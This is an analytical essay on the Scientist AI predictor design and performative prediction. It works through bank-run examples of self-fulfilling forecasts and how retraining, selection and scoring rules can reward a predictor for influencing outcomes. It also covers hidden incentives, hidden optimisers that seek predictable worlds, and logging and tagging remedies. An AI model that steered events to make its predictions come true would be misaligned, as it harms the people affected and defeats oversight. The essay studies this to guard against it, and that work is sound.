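Developers could avoid these problems by discarding every record that a released answer might have influenced, but they would lose the only direct evidence of how the world responds to the system. To decide whether to publish a warning, the guardrail has to estimate what depositors would do after reading it. Without records of such reactions, the estimate would rest on the prior and on older cases that may not be comparable, such as credit ratings or central bank forecasts. Losing these records is a particular problem for a system that doesn't act, because observation alone often can't separate causes from correlations.

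Discarding records can also bias the remaining data. Suppose a supervisor publishes forecasts for 500 fragile banks and none for 500 sound ones. Runs occur at 400 of the fragile banks and 25 of the sound ones, so the overall rate is 42.5 percent. If developers drop every bank that received a forecast, the rate in the remaining data is 5 percent, and they lose most of the information about fragile banks.

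The design doesn't treat every record that a prediction influenced as contamination. Bengio and colleagues even suggest staging toy cases that would create such records on purpose. The forecasts in these cases would have to come from an earlier Predictor, another system or the experimenters, because the current Predictor's released answers can't have caused any of its training data.

For example, 400 groups of volunteers could play a game in which a shared fund collapses if too many players withdraw. The experimenters would randomly show each group a forecast of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, or no forecast. With 100 groups in each condition, they could estimate each collapse rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Because the forecasts are assigned at random, the results would show whether they cause collapses in the game, whereas the 500 bank records could not show this for banks.

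The Predictor has to reuse causal mechanisms it has already learned, so what it learns about frightened players could inform its estimates about frightened bank depositors. But a volunteer with $10 at stake may react differently from someone with their life savings in a bank. The Predictor could learn from toy cases that forecasts affect people and roughly how, but it would need data from real releases to learn the size of the effect on real depositors.

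Learning how depositors react requires keeping the records of those releases, but it also requires that the forecasts varied for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition.

### Choosing among forecasts that would all come true

If several forecasts are self-consistent, Requirement 5.19 obliges the Scaffold to choose one by explicit criteria that people have audited. These may include how well a forecast satisfies the self-consistency condition, how a candidate performs on fixed tests, and the probability the Predictor assigns to it leading to a specified harm. The Scaffold is therefore allowed to take consequences into account, although the Predictor's training is not.

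If the harm is a bank run, the Scaffold should publish 0.059, since it leads to fewer runs than 0.5 or 0.941. This assumes the Predictor has learned the curve correctly.

Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a different approach a few months earlier. They noted that the choice could be made without regard to its consequences, for instance by picking the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If that means the most uncertain forecast, the choice on the bank-run curve is 0.5.

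| Rule for choosing | Published forecast | Runs per hundred banks |
|---|---|---|
| Least predicted harm | 0.059 | About 6 |
| Least commitment about the future | 0.5 | 50 |
| Random choice among the three | 0.059, 0.5 or 0.941 | 50 on average |

Choosing blindly keeps preferences about outcomes out of the system, but in this example about 44 in every hundred banks would be lost to runs. The audited rule avoids those runs by giving the Scaffold a goal. Bengio and colleagues accept that goal because people can inspect it, whereas a preference hidden in the Predictor's weights might go unnoticed.

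When no forecast is self-consistent, the Scaffold may publish the one that comes closest. This can conflict with preventing harm. In the earlier rescue example, a forecast of at least 50 percent cuts the chance of a run from 60 to 10 percent. If the supervisor publishes forecasts in whole percentages, 49 percent is the most nearly correct, off by 11 points, but it doesn't trigger the rescue. A forecast of 50 percent is off by 40 points but makes a run much less likely. The paper permits both criteria and doesn't rank them.

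The Scaffold's choice also affects the next dataset. If it always publishes 0.059 for banks of this kind, the new records will show about six runs per hundred banks and contain no evidence about how depositors react to other forecasts. A Predictor that doesn't account for the publication policy could wrongly infer from the low rate of runs that the banks are sound.

Bengio and colleagues ask that the dataset serve only as evidence, and they set aside the possibility that someone engineers it to steer later deployments. But the safety criteria of a Scaffold that prevents bank runs influence which outcomes developers can record, even though the Scaffold isn't an attacker. They require an audit of the choice of what to release, but don't propose a similar audit of which later records developers add.

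### Later statements and an older objection

LawZero's public accounts of the 2026 paper don't discuss where the next dataset comes from. LawZero describes the training signal as depending entirely on how well the Predictor's probabilities match the fixed dataset. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the paper's argument a formal case that rests on assumptions. It lists deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes and larger agentic systems among the things the argument does not cover, but does not mention retraining. It also says that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions. These could make the question of later datasets more pressing, since a system that acts would probably influence more of its later data than one that only answers questions.

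In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no newer paper on the Scientist AI design. The page also omitted the 2026 safety paper, so it is weak evidence that nothing newer exists.

An older objection applies to any system that learns only from past observations. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data may itself be a consequentialist (a system that chooses its outputs for their effects), because such systems are more general than collections of narrow rules and generality helps with prediction.

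Bengio and colleagues reply that such a hidden optimiser could cause serious harm only by making many coordinated errors on safety questions. They expect such patterns to be rare and argue that training doesn't directly favour them. They add that the current training run doesn't reward attempts to manipulate the collection of future data, because its dataset is fixed. This last point applies only to the current run, since the next would use data that such a Predictor had already had a chance to influence.

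## Whether successive retraining rewards influence on events

A Predictor can change events, and later versions can learn from the changed events, even if no version was ever rewarded for its influence. The problem is worse if retraining does reward influence. Versions that influence events would then be kept more often than versions that don't, and developers who only wanted accuracy would be selecting for influence.

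### Drifting and being selected

The forecast fell from 0.45 to 0.059 in thirteen rounds through drift. Each version copied the run rate that followed the previous forecast, and nobody compared versions. Selection requires such a comparison. For example, developers could release several versions in different regions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out most accurate. On the bank-run curve, drift and selection both lead towards the extremes, so we can't tell from the final forecast which one produced it.

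On other curves they separate. If depositors react more mildly, the true chance of a run might be f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q. The only self-consistent forecast is then 0.5, and each round of retraining removes a fifth of the distance to it. The expected squared error after release is

0.25 − 0.6(q − 0.5)²,

which is highest at 0.5 and lowest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.10. Retraining therefore settles on the forecast that a ranking by accuracy would put last. For the self-defeating bank managers, with f(q) = 1.1 − 1.2q near one half, the error is 0.25 + 3.4(q − 0.5)², and the two processes swap directions.

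| How people react | Retraining on the latest outcomes | Ranking by accuracy after release |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly self-fulfilling, slope 0.8 | Settles at 0.5 | Favours 0 and 1 |
| Self-defeating, slope −1.2 | Swings away from 0.5 | Favours 0.5 |
| Bank-run curve | Settles at 0.059 or 0.941 | Favours forecasts near either end |

For any straight line with slope s through the midpoint, the error is 0.25 − (2s − 1)(q − 0.5)². Ranking favours the extremes when s exceeds 0.5, but retraining moves steadily towards them only when s exceeds 1.

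Chance can also look like selection. If every forecast is exactly self-fulfilling, so that f(q) = q, and each version publishes the run rate among the last hundred banks, sampling error pushes the forecast up and down until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays. On average q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable runs are, falls by 1 percent a round and halves in about 69 rounds. The forecasts become more accurate without any selection, so a series of improving versions is weak evidence of selection.

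### Four premises

The case that retraining rewards influence has four premises.

1. Within a training run on fixed data, a candidate cannot lower its loss by changing the world.
2. Once a version is in use, its answers can change the outcomes on which people measure its accuracy.
3. Something passes from one version to the next, such as weights, settings, a checkpoint or the decision to keep a version.
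4. Somebody chooses what to pass on by accuracy after release.

If the last three hold, the series of runs rewards influence even though no single run does.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. Of the hundred banks that received a forecast of 0.8, 86 suffered runs. On those records, a candidate that answers 0.86 has a mean squared error of 0.12, and one that answers 0.059 has an error of 0.76, even though 0.059 would have been correct if the supervisor had published it. The second candidate gets no credit for the runs it could have prevented, because the outcomes are already recorded. Among self-fulfilling forecasts, fixed data therefore favour the one closest to the outcome that the previous release brought about, which is how drifting works.

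*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between the first two premises with diagrams in which arrows mark causal influence. In ordinary supervised learning, a system's answer and the true state of the world both affect its reward, but the answer does not affect the state. The diagram for self-fulfilling prophecies adds an arrow from the answer to the state. For example, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company goes bankrupt, and the system earns full reward for an accurate answer. A third diagram removes the incentive to influence events by basing the reward on what would have happened if nobody had read the answer.

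In a diagram of two training runs, arrows lead from the first Predictor's answers to the outcomes, then to the second dataset and the second Predictor. This path shows influence, but it has no diamond (utility node). The diagram would include one only if somebody scored the first Predictor, or whatever it passes on, on those outcomes.

Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on independent labels to keep acting after deployment as if its answers did not affect the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure how a model trained on historical data would treat its own influence. After one release, the dataset also contains cases in which a model very similar to the new one influenced depositors, and a candidate that accounts for this will fit the records better. However, training on these records does not reward a candidate for using that influence. Even if it models exactly how a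 forecast of 0.941 leads depositors to empty a bank, being disposed to publish that forecast does not improve its score during that training run.

Knowledge of how its predictions influence events would matter if a network had somehow acquired accuracy as a goal of its own. Hubinger and colleagues argue that even a model concerned only with its current prediction would then have reason to look for a self-consistent forecast whose outcome is nearly certain. They find this alarming because highly predictable worlds are not generally good, and living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People may also help fulfil a forecast they dislike. For example, someone who hears that a share price will fall is still better off selling, even if every shareholder would prefer that it rose.

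None of the four premises requires a model to reason about itself. Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story from October 2019, explores a predictor of this kind. He connected it with inner optimisers, which are goal-directed processes that training might produce inside a network. An engineer in the story defends the machine by saying that its answer isn't really separate from the observation it expects. If so, the machine does not consider how the observation would depend on its answer, and it won't search for self-fulfilling prophecies. But a version that publishes 0.059 still builds up a better record than one that publishes 0.5, even if it doesn't represent the fact that depositors read its prediction, and selection would act on that record.

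Whether the third and fourth premises hold depends on how developers work. A team that fine-tunes last year's weights on this year's data passes something from one version to the next, but it does not select among versions if it has only one line of them and always releases the newest. A team that restores the old version whenever live accuracy falls satisfies both premises. So does a team that reuses a learning rate or a prior because the version that had it performed well in public use.

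### What a ranking by accuracy favours

On the bank-run curve, the expected squared error is 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5, but only about 0.056 for a forecast of 0.059 or 0.941, where runs are more predictable.

A developer comparing the two versions after only ten outcomes would nearly always prefer the more extreme one. A forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the bank suffers a run. Over ten banks, a forecast of 0.059 has a higher average squared error than that only if three or more suffer runs, which has a probability of about 2 percent.

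The same ranking favors neither 0.059 nor 0.941, even though one leads to far more bank runs than the other. Which one prevails depends on luck or the starting point. Rewarding accuracy therefore neither rewards bank failures nor protects against them.

A rule for restoring old versions can favour the less well calibrated of two forecasts. Suppose the current version publishes 0.7, which leads to runs at 75.6 percent of banks, and a new version publishes 0.6, which leads to runs at 63.3 percent. The new forecast is off by about three points, and the old one by nearly six. But the new forecast's expected squared error is higher, at 0.233 compared with 0.188, because runs are harder to predict when they happen at 63 percent of banks than at 76 percent. A developer who looked only at squared error would restore the old version.

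### An outer loop that changed its own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing the training method but not the measure of success could make a learner exploit its influence. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a system's data caused by the system's own behaviour. They call an incentive hidden when it exists but the learner would not learn to pursue it, even with unlimited capacity and experience.

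The first test is a small prediction problem. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But whenever its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is larger than 0.25, a learner that always makes this prediction has a lower total error than one that always predicts zero.

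Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this, because it reduced each step's error separately. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth, including their weights, and randomly alters the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often began to make the bad prediction. The loss function had not changed, but the copying step favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their current task easier.

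The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the reward at the next step by one point. Training counted only the current reward, so the agent should always have defected. Again the ordinary method passed and population-based training often failed. It failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals between copying.

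One result complicates the four premises. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed the second test in three of five runs with no population and no copying. In those three runs the agent cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it had usually also cooperated at the previous step and was collecting the extra point for that. Q-learning credited the point to the current move. It follows from the rewards that cooperation looks at least as good as defection once a cooperating agent is 50 percentage points more likely than a defecting one to have cooperated at the previous step.

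This shows that training can reward influence even when no one ranks versions, though it isn't a counterexample to the first premise, because the agent's data kept changing as it learned. A bank supervisor's forecasts also tend to repeat, so if a calm forecast last year left depositors calmer this year, a Predictor could wrongly credit the calm to this year's forecast.

The third experiment simulated a news service. Users clicked on articles, grew more interested in whatever topic the service put first, and used the service more or less depending on whether they liked that topic. The recommender was a one-layer network, and Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. At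 the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more change than the ordinary method when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below.

The researchers stress that these are toy environments into which they built the possibility of influence. The contrast between two training methods with the same objective is the result that carries over to a Scientist AI. Copying the best performers between rounds of live use is a compressed version of what a company does when it keeps its most successful model.

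### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It places each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In both tests this reduced the bad behaviour to nearly the level of the ordinary methods, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

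The remedy has a further limit for published forecasts, because their influence can be rewarded immediately. In the two small tests, the reward for influence always came one step late, so the researchers had time to move the learner first. But a forecast of 0.059 calms the depositors of the bank it concerns, and developers score the forecast on that same bank's outcome. Moving versions between regions each year would redirect any benefit that lasted into the following year, but not the immediate benefit.

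### Why the best score seldom goes to a self-consistent forecast

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so someone who can't affect an event gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this generally fails when the report affects the event. A forecast is self-consistent if it equals the event's probability once the forecast has been reported. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a response to forecasts under which exactly one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild conditions on how people's responses vary, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

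This happens for the same reason that 0.014 scores better than 0.059 on the bank-run curve. A slight misstatement adds almost no error, and it can make the outcome predictable enough to more than offset that error.

When forecasts of a yes-or-no event are scored by squared error, the paper's bound on the best-scoring forecast's error is the slope of the response at that forecast times the forecast's distance from one half. At a forecast of 0.014, the slope is about 0.075 and the distance about 0.486, so the bound is a little under four percentage points, which matches the actual error. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

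Developers ranking real versions would take a long time to detect this last improvement. The expected errors at 0.014 and 0.059 differ by only about 0.006, so developers would need roughly 9,000 banks per version before the gap reached two standard errors. Selection would push forecasts away from one half after a handful of outcomes, but would push them to understate the danger only much later, if at all.

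Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error arbitrarily small, but the stakes become impractically uneven. With a maximum slope of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, their formula makes the score about 130,000 times as sensitive to small errors near two-thirds as near one half. Such a rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and built a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits.

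Another approach is to make a separate forecast for each of several conditions. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove that a correct set of such forecasts always exists if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the condition. In the earlier rescue example, where no single forecast was correct, a bank has a 10 percent chance of a run if the authorities step in and a 60 percent chance if they don't. Both numbers stay correct whatever the supervisor publishes.

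Ordinary scores can still reward a false forecast here. Suppose the authorities rescue the bank only if the forecasts show that doing so would reduce the risk by at least 55 percentage points. Honest forecasts show a reduction of 50, so the authorities don't step in, and the expected squared error is 0.24. If the forecaster raises the forecast for no rescue from 60 to 70 percent, the authorities rescue the bank. Developers then score only the forecast for a rescue, which is correct and has an expected squared error of 0.09, and they never test the false one.

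Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring a forecast by its distance from the true probability instead of from each outcome. If two similar banks receive the same forecast q, one can estimate the square of that distance by multiplying (y₁ − q) by (y₂ − q), where each y is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. When the two outcomes are independent, the product averages (f(q) − q)², where f(q) is the true probability of a run given the forecast. The three self-consistent forecasts then tie at zero, and the score no longer rewards a more predictable world. Panic that spreads from one bank to the other would bias the estimate, and the tied scores give no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to six runs over the one that leads to 94.

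### Learning from questions that have already resolved

Language models can also learn to forecast through reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, each answer is scored against what happened, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Bengio and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning whose reward creates a preference about the future state of the world. Whether a forecasting score creates such a preference depends mostly on dates.

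If every question resolved before the model answered it, the model's answers cannot have affected the outcomes. Training may sample sixteen answers to one question, but all sixteen are scored against the same outcome, so their rewards differ only by how close they are to it. Earlier models' published forecasts may have influenced some of the outcomes, which makes the records subject to outcome feedback, but training does not reward the new model for that influence.

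With open questions and published answers, the situation changes. Let a model try forecasts of 0.04 and 0.08 for banks on the bank-run curve.

| Forecast | Expected squared error against a fixed run rate of 5.9% | Expected squared error if depositors read the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0559 | 0.0515 |
| 0.08 | 0.0560 | 0.0621 |

The two score almost equally against closed records, but the lower one scores clearly better in live use. Training would move the model towards it without any information about why it scores better. The stop-gradient in the Scientist AI design would not prevent this, because it blocks a signal that training computes through a simulated release. Here the signal arrives in the score, after real depositors have reacted.

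A team that trained only on resolved questions could still reward influence on events when choosing between models. If it entered five finished models in a public forecasting tournament and continued work on the winner, it would be selecting for accuracy after release. This would hardly matter for questions about the weather, but it would for questions about elections, share prices or banks if enough people followed the forecasts to affect the outcome.

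### Starting again from random weights

Bengio and colleagues reject the fourth premise of the selection argument, because they let developers choose checkpoints only by measures computed from the fixed dataset. A developer who also wanted to avoid inherited weights would start every run from new random weights.

Starting afresh at each retraining limits the damage if developers break the rule against selecting on performance after release. Suppose one random start in a million would lead to a dangerous Predictor, and developers release eight finished versions and keep the best performer. The chance of keeping a dangerous one is at most eight in a million, however well it performs, because that is roughly the chance that any of the eight is dangerous. If they start afresh next year, the limit is the same. Suppose instead that they maintain a very large population, keep the best eighth each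 year and refill the population with copies. The dangerous share can grow eightfold each year, so it could rise from one in a million to 3.3 percent after five years.

Oesterheld and colleagues give some theoretical support for the reply. When repeated retraining settles on a self-consistent forecast, which one it settles on depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on the score. They suggest that an AI trained this way could be safer, since its forecasts would be honest and it would not choose among them to serve a goal. On this account, retraining does not reward influence on events, but the forecasts still drift.

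Developers can also carry information from one retraining to the next. They choose the prior, the network's size and the sources of data, and after several years of use they will know which earlier choices coincided with good public results, even if a rule restricts the training code. The influence of such choices is limited, because picking one of eight options conveys at most three bits of information, and fifty such choices convey at most 150. That is far too little to specify a detailed plan, but pushing forecasts away from one half takes only a bit or two.

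Users also choose between models, and the dataset can pass on the effects of their choices even if every training run starts from random weights. Imagine two Scientist AI services for similar banks. One publishes a 0.5 probability of a run and the other publishes 0.059, and both forecasts are correct. If each covers half the banks, the combined records show runs at about 28 percent of them. Most supervisors then notice that the second service has smaller errors and switch to it, so it covers 90 percent of the banks and the combined rate falls to about 10 percent. A new Predictor that learned the overall rate from those records would begin much closer to 0.059, because the more popular service had supplied more of its data. Had the second service published 0.941, its record would have been just as good and supervisors would have had the same reason to switch, but the combined rate would have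 been about 90 percent. In this example the supervisors, rather than the developers, choose by accuracy after release, and a rule about training doesn't apply to them.

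## Logging answers and tagging the data they touched

When most supervisors switched to the service with the better record, the combined rate of bank runs fell from 28 to 10 percent. A new Predictor trained on this data could have attributed the drop to sounder banks. If each record had included the forecast that the bank received, the data would have supported a better explanation. Developers can supply those forecasts by logging what the system releases and attaching the relevant entries to later data.

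### What a log needs to hold

The Scientist AI design already includes part of a log. Bengio and colleagues attach a source, venue and date to each recorded claim, so a record can show, for example, that version 3 of the Predictor gave a probability of 0.8 on the supervisor's website on 3 March. Their formal language also has a true-or-false statement for each bit of every answer a given version might release, and one for whether it released anything.

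The 2026 safety paper doesn't specify a log format. Source, venue and date are not enough to estimate an answer's effect, and research on other predictive systems suggests recording more.

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Will Bank A suffer a run by June? | Nobody can match the answer to an outcome |
| Exact answer | 0.8 | Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 look alike |
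| Model version | Version 3 | Analysts confuse one version's effects with another's |
| Time | 3 March, 9:00 | The answer may have come after the run began |
| Who saw it | Visitors to the supervisor's website | An answer that nobody read looks like a released one |
| What they did | The supervisor inspected the bank | The inspection's effect looks like the forecast's |
| Chance of release | 0.9 | Analysts can't reweight the records |

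The people a forecast is about belong in the "who saw it" entry too. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra care and exaggerates symptoms to qualify. This entry and the next will often be incomplete. A supervisor can log its own inspections but not what depositors tell their neighbours, and a log of named readers and their actions would raise privacy problems.

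### Reweighting by the chance of release

Recording the chance that the Scaffold would release an answer, as well as whether it did, lets analysts use records made under one policy to estimate what would have happened under another. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains the method using the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing.

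Suppose the Scaffold uses a lottery to decide whether to publish each forecast. It publishes 90 percent of forecasts for fragile banks and 10 percent of those for sound ones.

| | Fragile banks | Sound banks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of withholding the forecast | 10% | 90% |
| Banks without a forecast | 50 | 450 |
| Runs among them | 15 | 45 |
| Weight of each bank | 1/0.1 = 10 | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 |
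| Runs after weighting | 150 | 50 |

We want to know how many of the 1,000 banks would have had runs if the supervisor had published nothing. Among the 500 banks without a forecast, 60 had runs, or 12 percent. That rate is too low because nine in ten of those banks were sound, compared with half of all 1,000. To correct for this, we count each run as one divided by the chance that its bank would get no forecast, which gives 200 runs per 1,000 banks, or 20 percent.

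In general, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ × P*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if bank i had a run and 0 otherwise, xᵢ is the bank's condition, and aᵢ is what the Scaffold did. P is the policy that was in force, and P* is the policy we are asking about.

The method requires truly random decisions, because no weight can replace cases that never occurred. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the Scaffold withheld only one in a thousand forecasts for fragile banks, one run at a fragile bank whose forecast was withheld would count as 1,000 runs, and the estimate would come to 105 percent.

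Bottou and colleagues deal with this by setting very large weights to zero and then widening the answer to allow for the cases left out. In the bank example, leaving out every fragile bank would remove half the total. The sound banks contribute 5 percentage points, and the missing half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the rate must lie between 5 and 55 percent. That range is correct but too wide to be very useful.

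A log of predictions and outcomes can mislead when nothing in it was random. On 4,000 Bing pages, users clicked the second advertisement 7.5 percent of the time when the system had predicted many clicks for the top one, and 6.2 percent otherwise. When Bottou and colleagues split the pages by the prediction for the second advertisement, the comparison reversed in both groups, with a high prediction for the top advertisement now going with fewer clicks on the second (4.8 against 5.1 percent in one group and 15.6 against 18.1 percent in the other). The most likely explanation is that people who were looking to buy something raised both the predictions and the clicks. Bottou and colleagues warn that another unrecorded factor could reverse the result again.

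Analysts can sometimes estimate the chances afterwards. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) did so for an advertising log from the company CyberAgent, and used the estimates to compare the company's policy with an alternative. But the estimates can be wrong if the log omits a fact that influenced the original decision. Storing each chance when the Scaffold makes the decision is much easier.

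### Three ways to use a tag

An exposure tag connects a log entry to a later outcome. The record of a run in April might carry a tag showing that the supervisor published 0.8 for that bank in March. During training, the context x can include the tag along with the bank's accounts when the network estimates the probability of the run. Developers can also use tags to drop exposed records or give them less weight.

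Suppose a lottery selected 600 of 1,000 similar banks to receive a published forecast giving a 0.8 probability of a run. Runs occurred at 480 of those 600 banks and at 120 of the other 400.

| Treatment of exposed records | Estimated chance of a run without a forecast | Estimated chance with one |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the tags | 60% | 60% |
| Drop the records | 30% | No estimate |
| Give them a quarter of the usual weight | 44% | 44% |
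| Keep them and condition on the tag | 30% | 80% |

Only conditioning on the tag lets the model predict correctly both what happens to a bank without a forecast and what happens to a bank after a forecast is published. If developers drop the tagged records, the model's predictions are right for banks without a forecast, but developers lose the information they need before publishing another one. If they reduce the records' weight, the model blends the two cases and its predictions are wrong for both.

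Reduced weights have worked better for text, where a tag is often only a guess. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained small language models on mixtures of human and machine-written text over ten generations. They weighted the sampling of each passage by a detector's estimate of how likely it was that a person had written it. This prevented the decline they saw when they kept everything, and for one version of GPT-2 the final perplexity was 26 percent lower. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, weighted sampling also beat a perfect filter that removed all machine-written text. Some of that advantage may come from having more text, since the weighted sample was three times as large as the filtered one.

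It makes sense to keep some machine-written text in the training data because it can still teach a model grammar. But a bank run that a forecast caused doesn't help a model estimate how often bank runs happen without forecasts.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) keeps the data and conditions on a tag, although its tags mark harmful text rather than exposure to the model's predictions. It inserts a special marker at random points in unsafe passages, amounting to 5 percent of their length. When the finished model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations likely to produce the marker.

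### Stopping at the deployment date

Developers could avoid tags by dropping every record made after the Predictor's first release, since none of its answers could have affected the records that remain. The cut-off would have to apply to the date of the record rather than the date of the event, because an account of a 2025 bank run written in 2031 may reflect what the Predictor published in the meantime.

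The drawback is that the system's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose the rate of bank runs without a forecast is 30 percent at deployment and rises by one percentage point a year as banking moves onto phones. After ten years the true rate is 40 percent, but a Predictor trained on the old records still gives 30 percent.

A cut-off date that varied by subject would exclude less data. Forecasts can't affect eclipses or the mass of the electron, so developers could keep adding astronomical and physical measurements while freezing the records on banks and elections. Many subjects fall in between. A published forecast doesn't change how a drug works, but it may change which patients take it. The cut-off also doesn't remove the influence of other AI systems already in use before that date.

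### When a fifth of the unexposed records were exposed

Suppose again that the true chance of a run is 30 percent without a forecast and 80 percent with one. Developers have tagged a group of banks "unexposed", but at a fifth of them depositors had in fact read a forecast. The run rate in the group is then

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%.

The wrong tags raise the estimate by a third, and collecting more records with the same share of wrong tags won't reduce the error. If tags are also wrong in the other direction, so that a fifth of the "exposed" banks had no forecast, the rate in that group falls from 80 to 70 percent. The forecast then appears to add 30 percentage points when it actually adds 50.

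These errors make publishing look safer than it is. The guardrail would calculate that releasing the forecast raises the log-odds of a run by 2.23 with correct tags, but by only 1.25 with both kinds of error, which is much closer to the limit of 1 in the earlier example. The same errors could make a weaker but still harmful effect appear to be below the limit.

Developers can correct the estimate if they know how many tags are wrong. Let r₁ be the true run rate with a forecast and λ the share of "unexposed" records that were exposed. The true rate without a forecast is

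r₀ = (observed rate − λr₁) / (1 − λ) = (0.40 − 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 0.30.

If they believed only a tenth of the tags were wrong, they would get 36 percent. They could estimate λ by asking depositors at a random sample of the "unexposed" banks what they had read. A sample of 200 banks would give a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The correction assumes that the wrongly tagged banks resemble the rest, which may not be true if nervous depositors follow the news more closely.

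### News, prices and missing entries

A forecast can affect people who never read it. A newspaper may report it. Or investors may sell the bank's shares in response, and a depositor who sees the price fall may withdraw their money without knowing the forecast exists. A log of visitors to the supervisor's website wouldn't record either case.

Bottou and colleagues encountered a similar problem at Bing. They could easily divide users at random between two versions of the system, but advertisers were harder to divide because several compete in each auction. They concluded that controlling for both at once is probably impossible. Banks also share investors, news coverage and depositors, so a forecast about one bank can affect another bank that received no forecast.

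A policy based on the forecasts can affect every bank at once. Suppose the government reads the forecasts and raises the limit on deposit insurance, which cuts the run rate by 10 percentage points everywhere. The rate falls equally for banks tagged as exposed and banks tagged as unexposed, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the effect. Strictly speaking, every later bank record is then exposed, and if developers dropped them all, they would be back to using a cut-off date.

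A more useful tag would therefore have several values, such as direct exposure, exposure through news or prices, exposure through policy, and no known exposure, plus "unknown" for missing entries. Treating missing entries as unexposed creates the error described above, and treating them all as exposed dilutes the exposed group. Dropping these records can also bias the data, because staff are most likely to skip the paperwork during a crisis, when model runs are common.

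Some evidence suggests that "unknown" is a workable value. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained language models with the name of the source website in front of each document. Average scores on ten tasks were 55.7 without names and 56.7 with them. When they named only the most common sites, which supplied 42 percent of the text, and marked the rest "unknown", the average was about 56.4. They ran each experiment once, so these small differences are only a rough guide.

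### Detecting machine-written text

When developers can't reliably tell where text came from, they may try to detect whether a machine wrote it. Drayson and colleagues' best detector was 94.8 percent accurate on familiar kinds of text and 86.1 percent accurate when the subjects and the text-generating model were new to it.

The share of "human" tags that are wrong also depends on how much of the text is machine-written. Suppose the detector is 86.1 percent accurate on both human and machine-written text. If half the text is machine-written, about 14 percent of what the detector labels human is actually machine-written. If 80 percent of the text is machine-written, that figure rises to 39 percent.

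Developers can recognise their own system's text by searching the log for it or by checking for a watermark, a statistical pattern built into a model's choice of words. Searching the log is more reliable. A watermark might help identify a long explanation, but a forecast of "0.8" is too short to contain one, and a journalist who paraphrases the explanation may remove the watermark.

Neither method can show whether a forecast influenced an event such as a bank run, because the dataset records only the outcome and there is no text to examine.

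### Whether networks use the tags

Most of the evidence on training with tags comes from language models. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with website names on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) performed as well as one trained without them on 240 billion. Random codes worked as well as the names, so the tags only needed to identify which documents came from the same site. An exposure tag could likewise be an arbitrary version number.

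The tags also affected the finished model's answers. It answered 60.9 percent of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6 percent when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could also improve results, which suggests that a Predictor might answer confidently when a query has a tag it never saw in training, such as the number of a version that was never released.

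Models can come to depend on tags. When Gao and colleagues tagged every training document and then tested the model without tags, its average score fell to 50.3. They avoided this by leaving the tags out of the last 10 percent of training.

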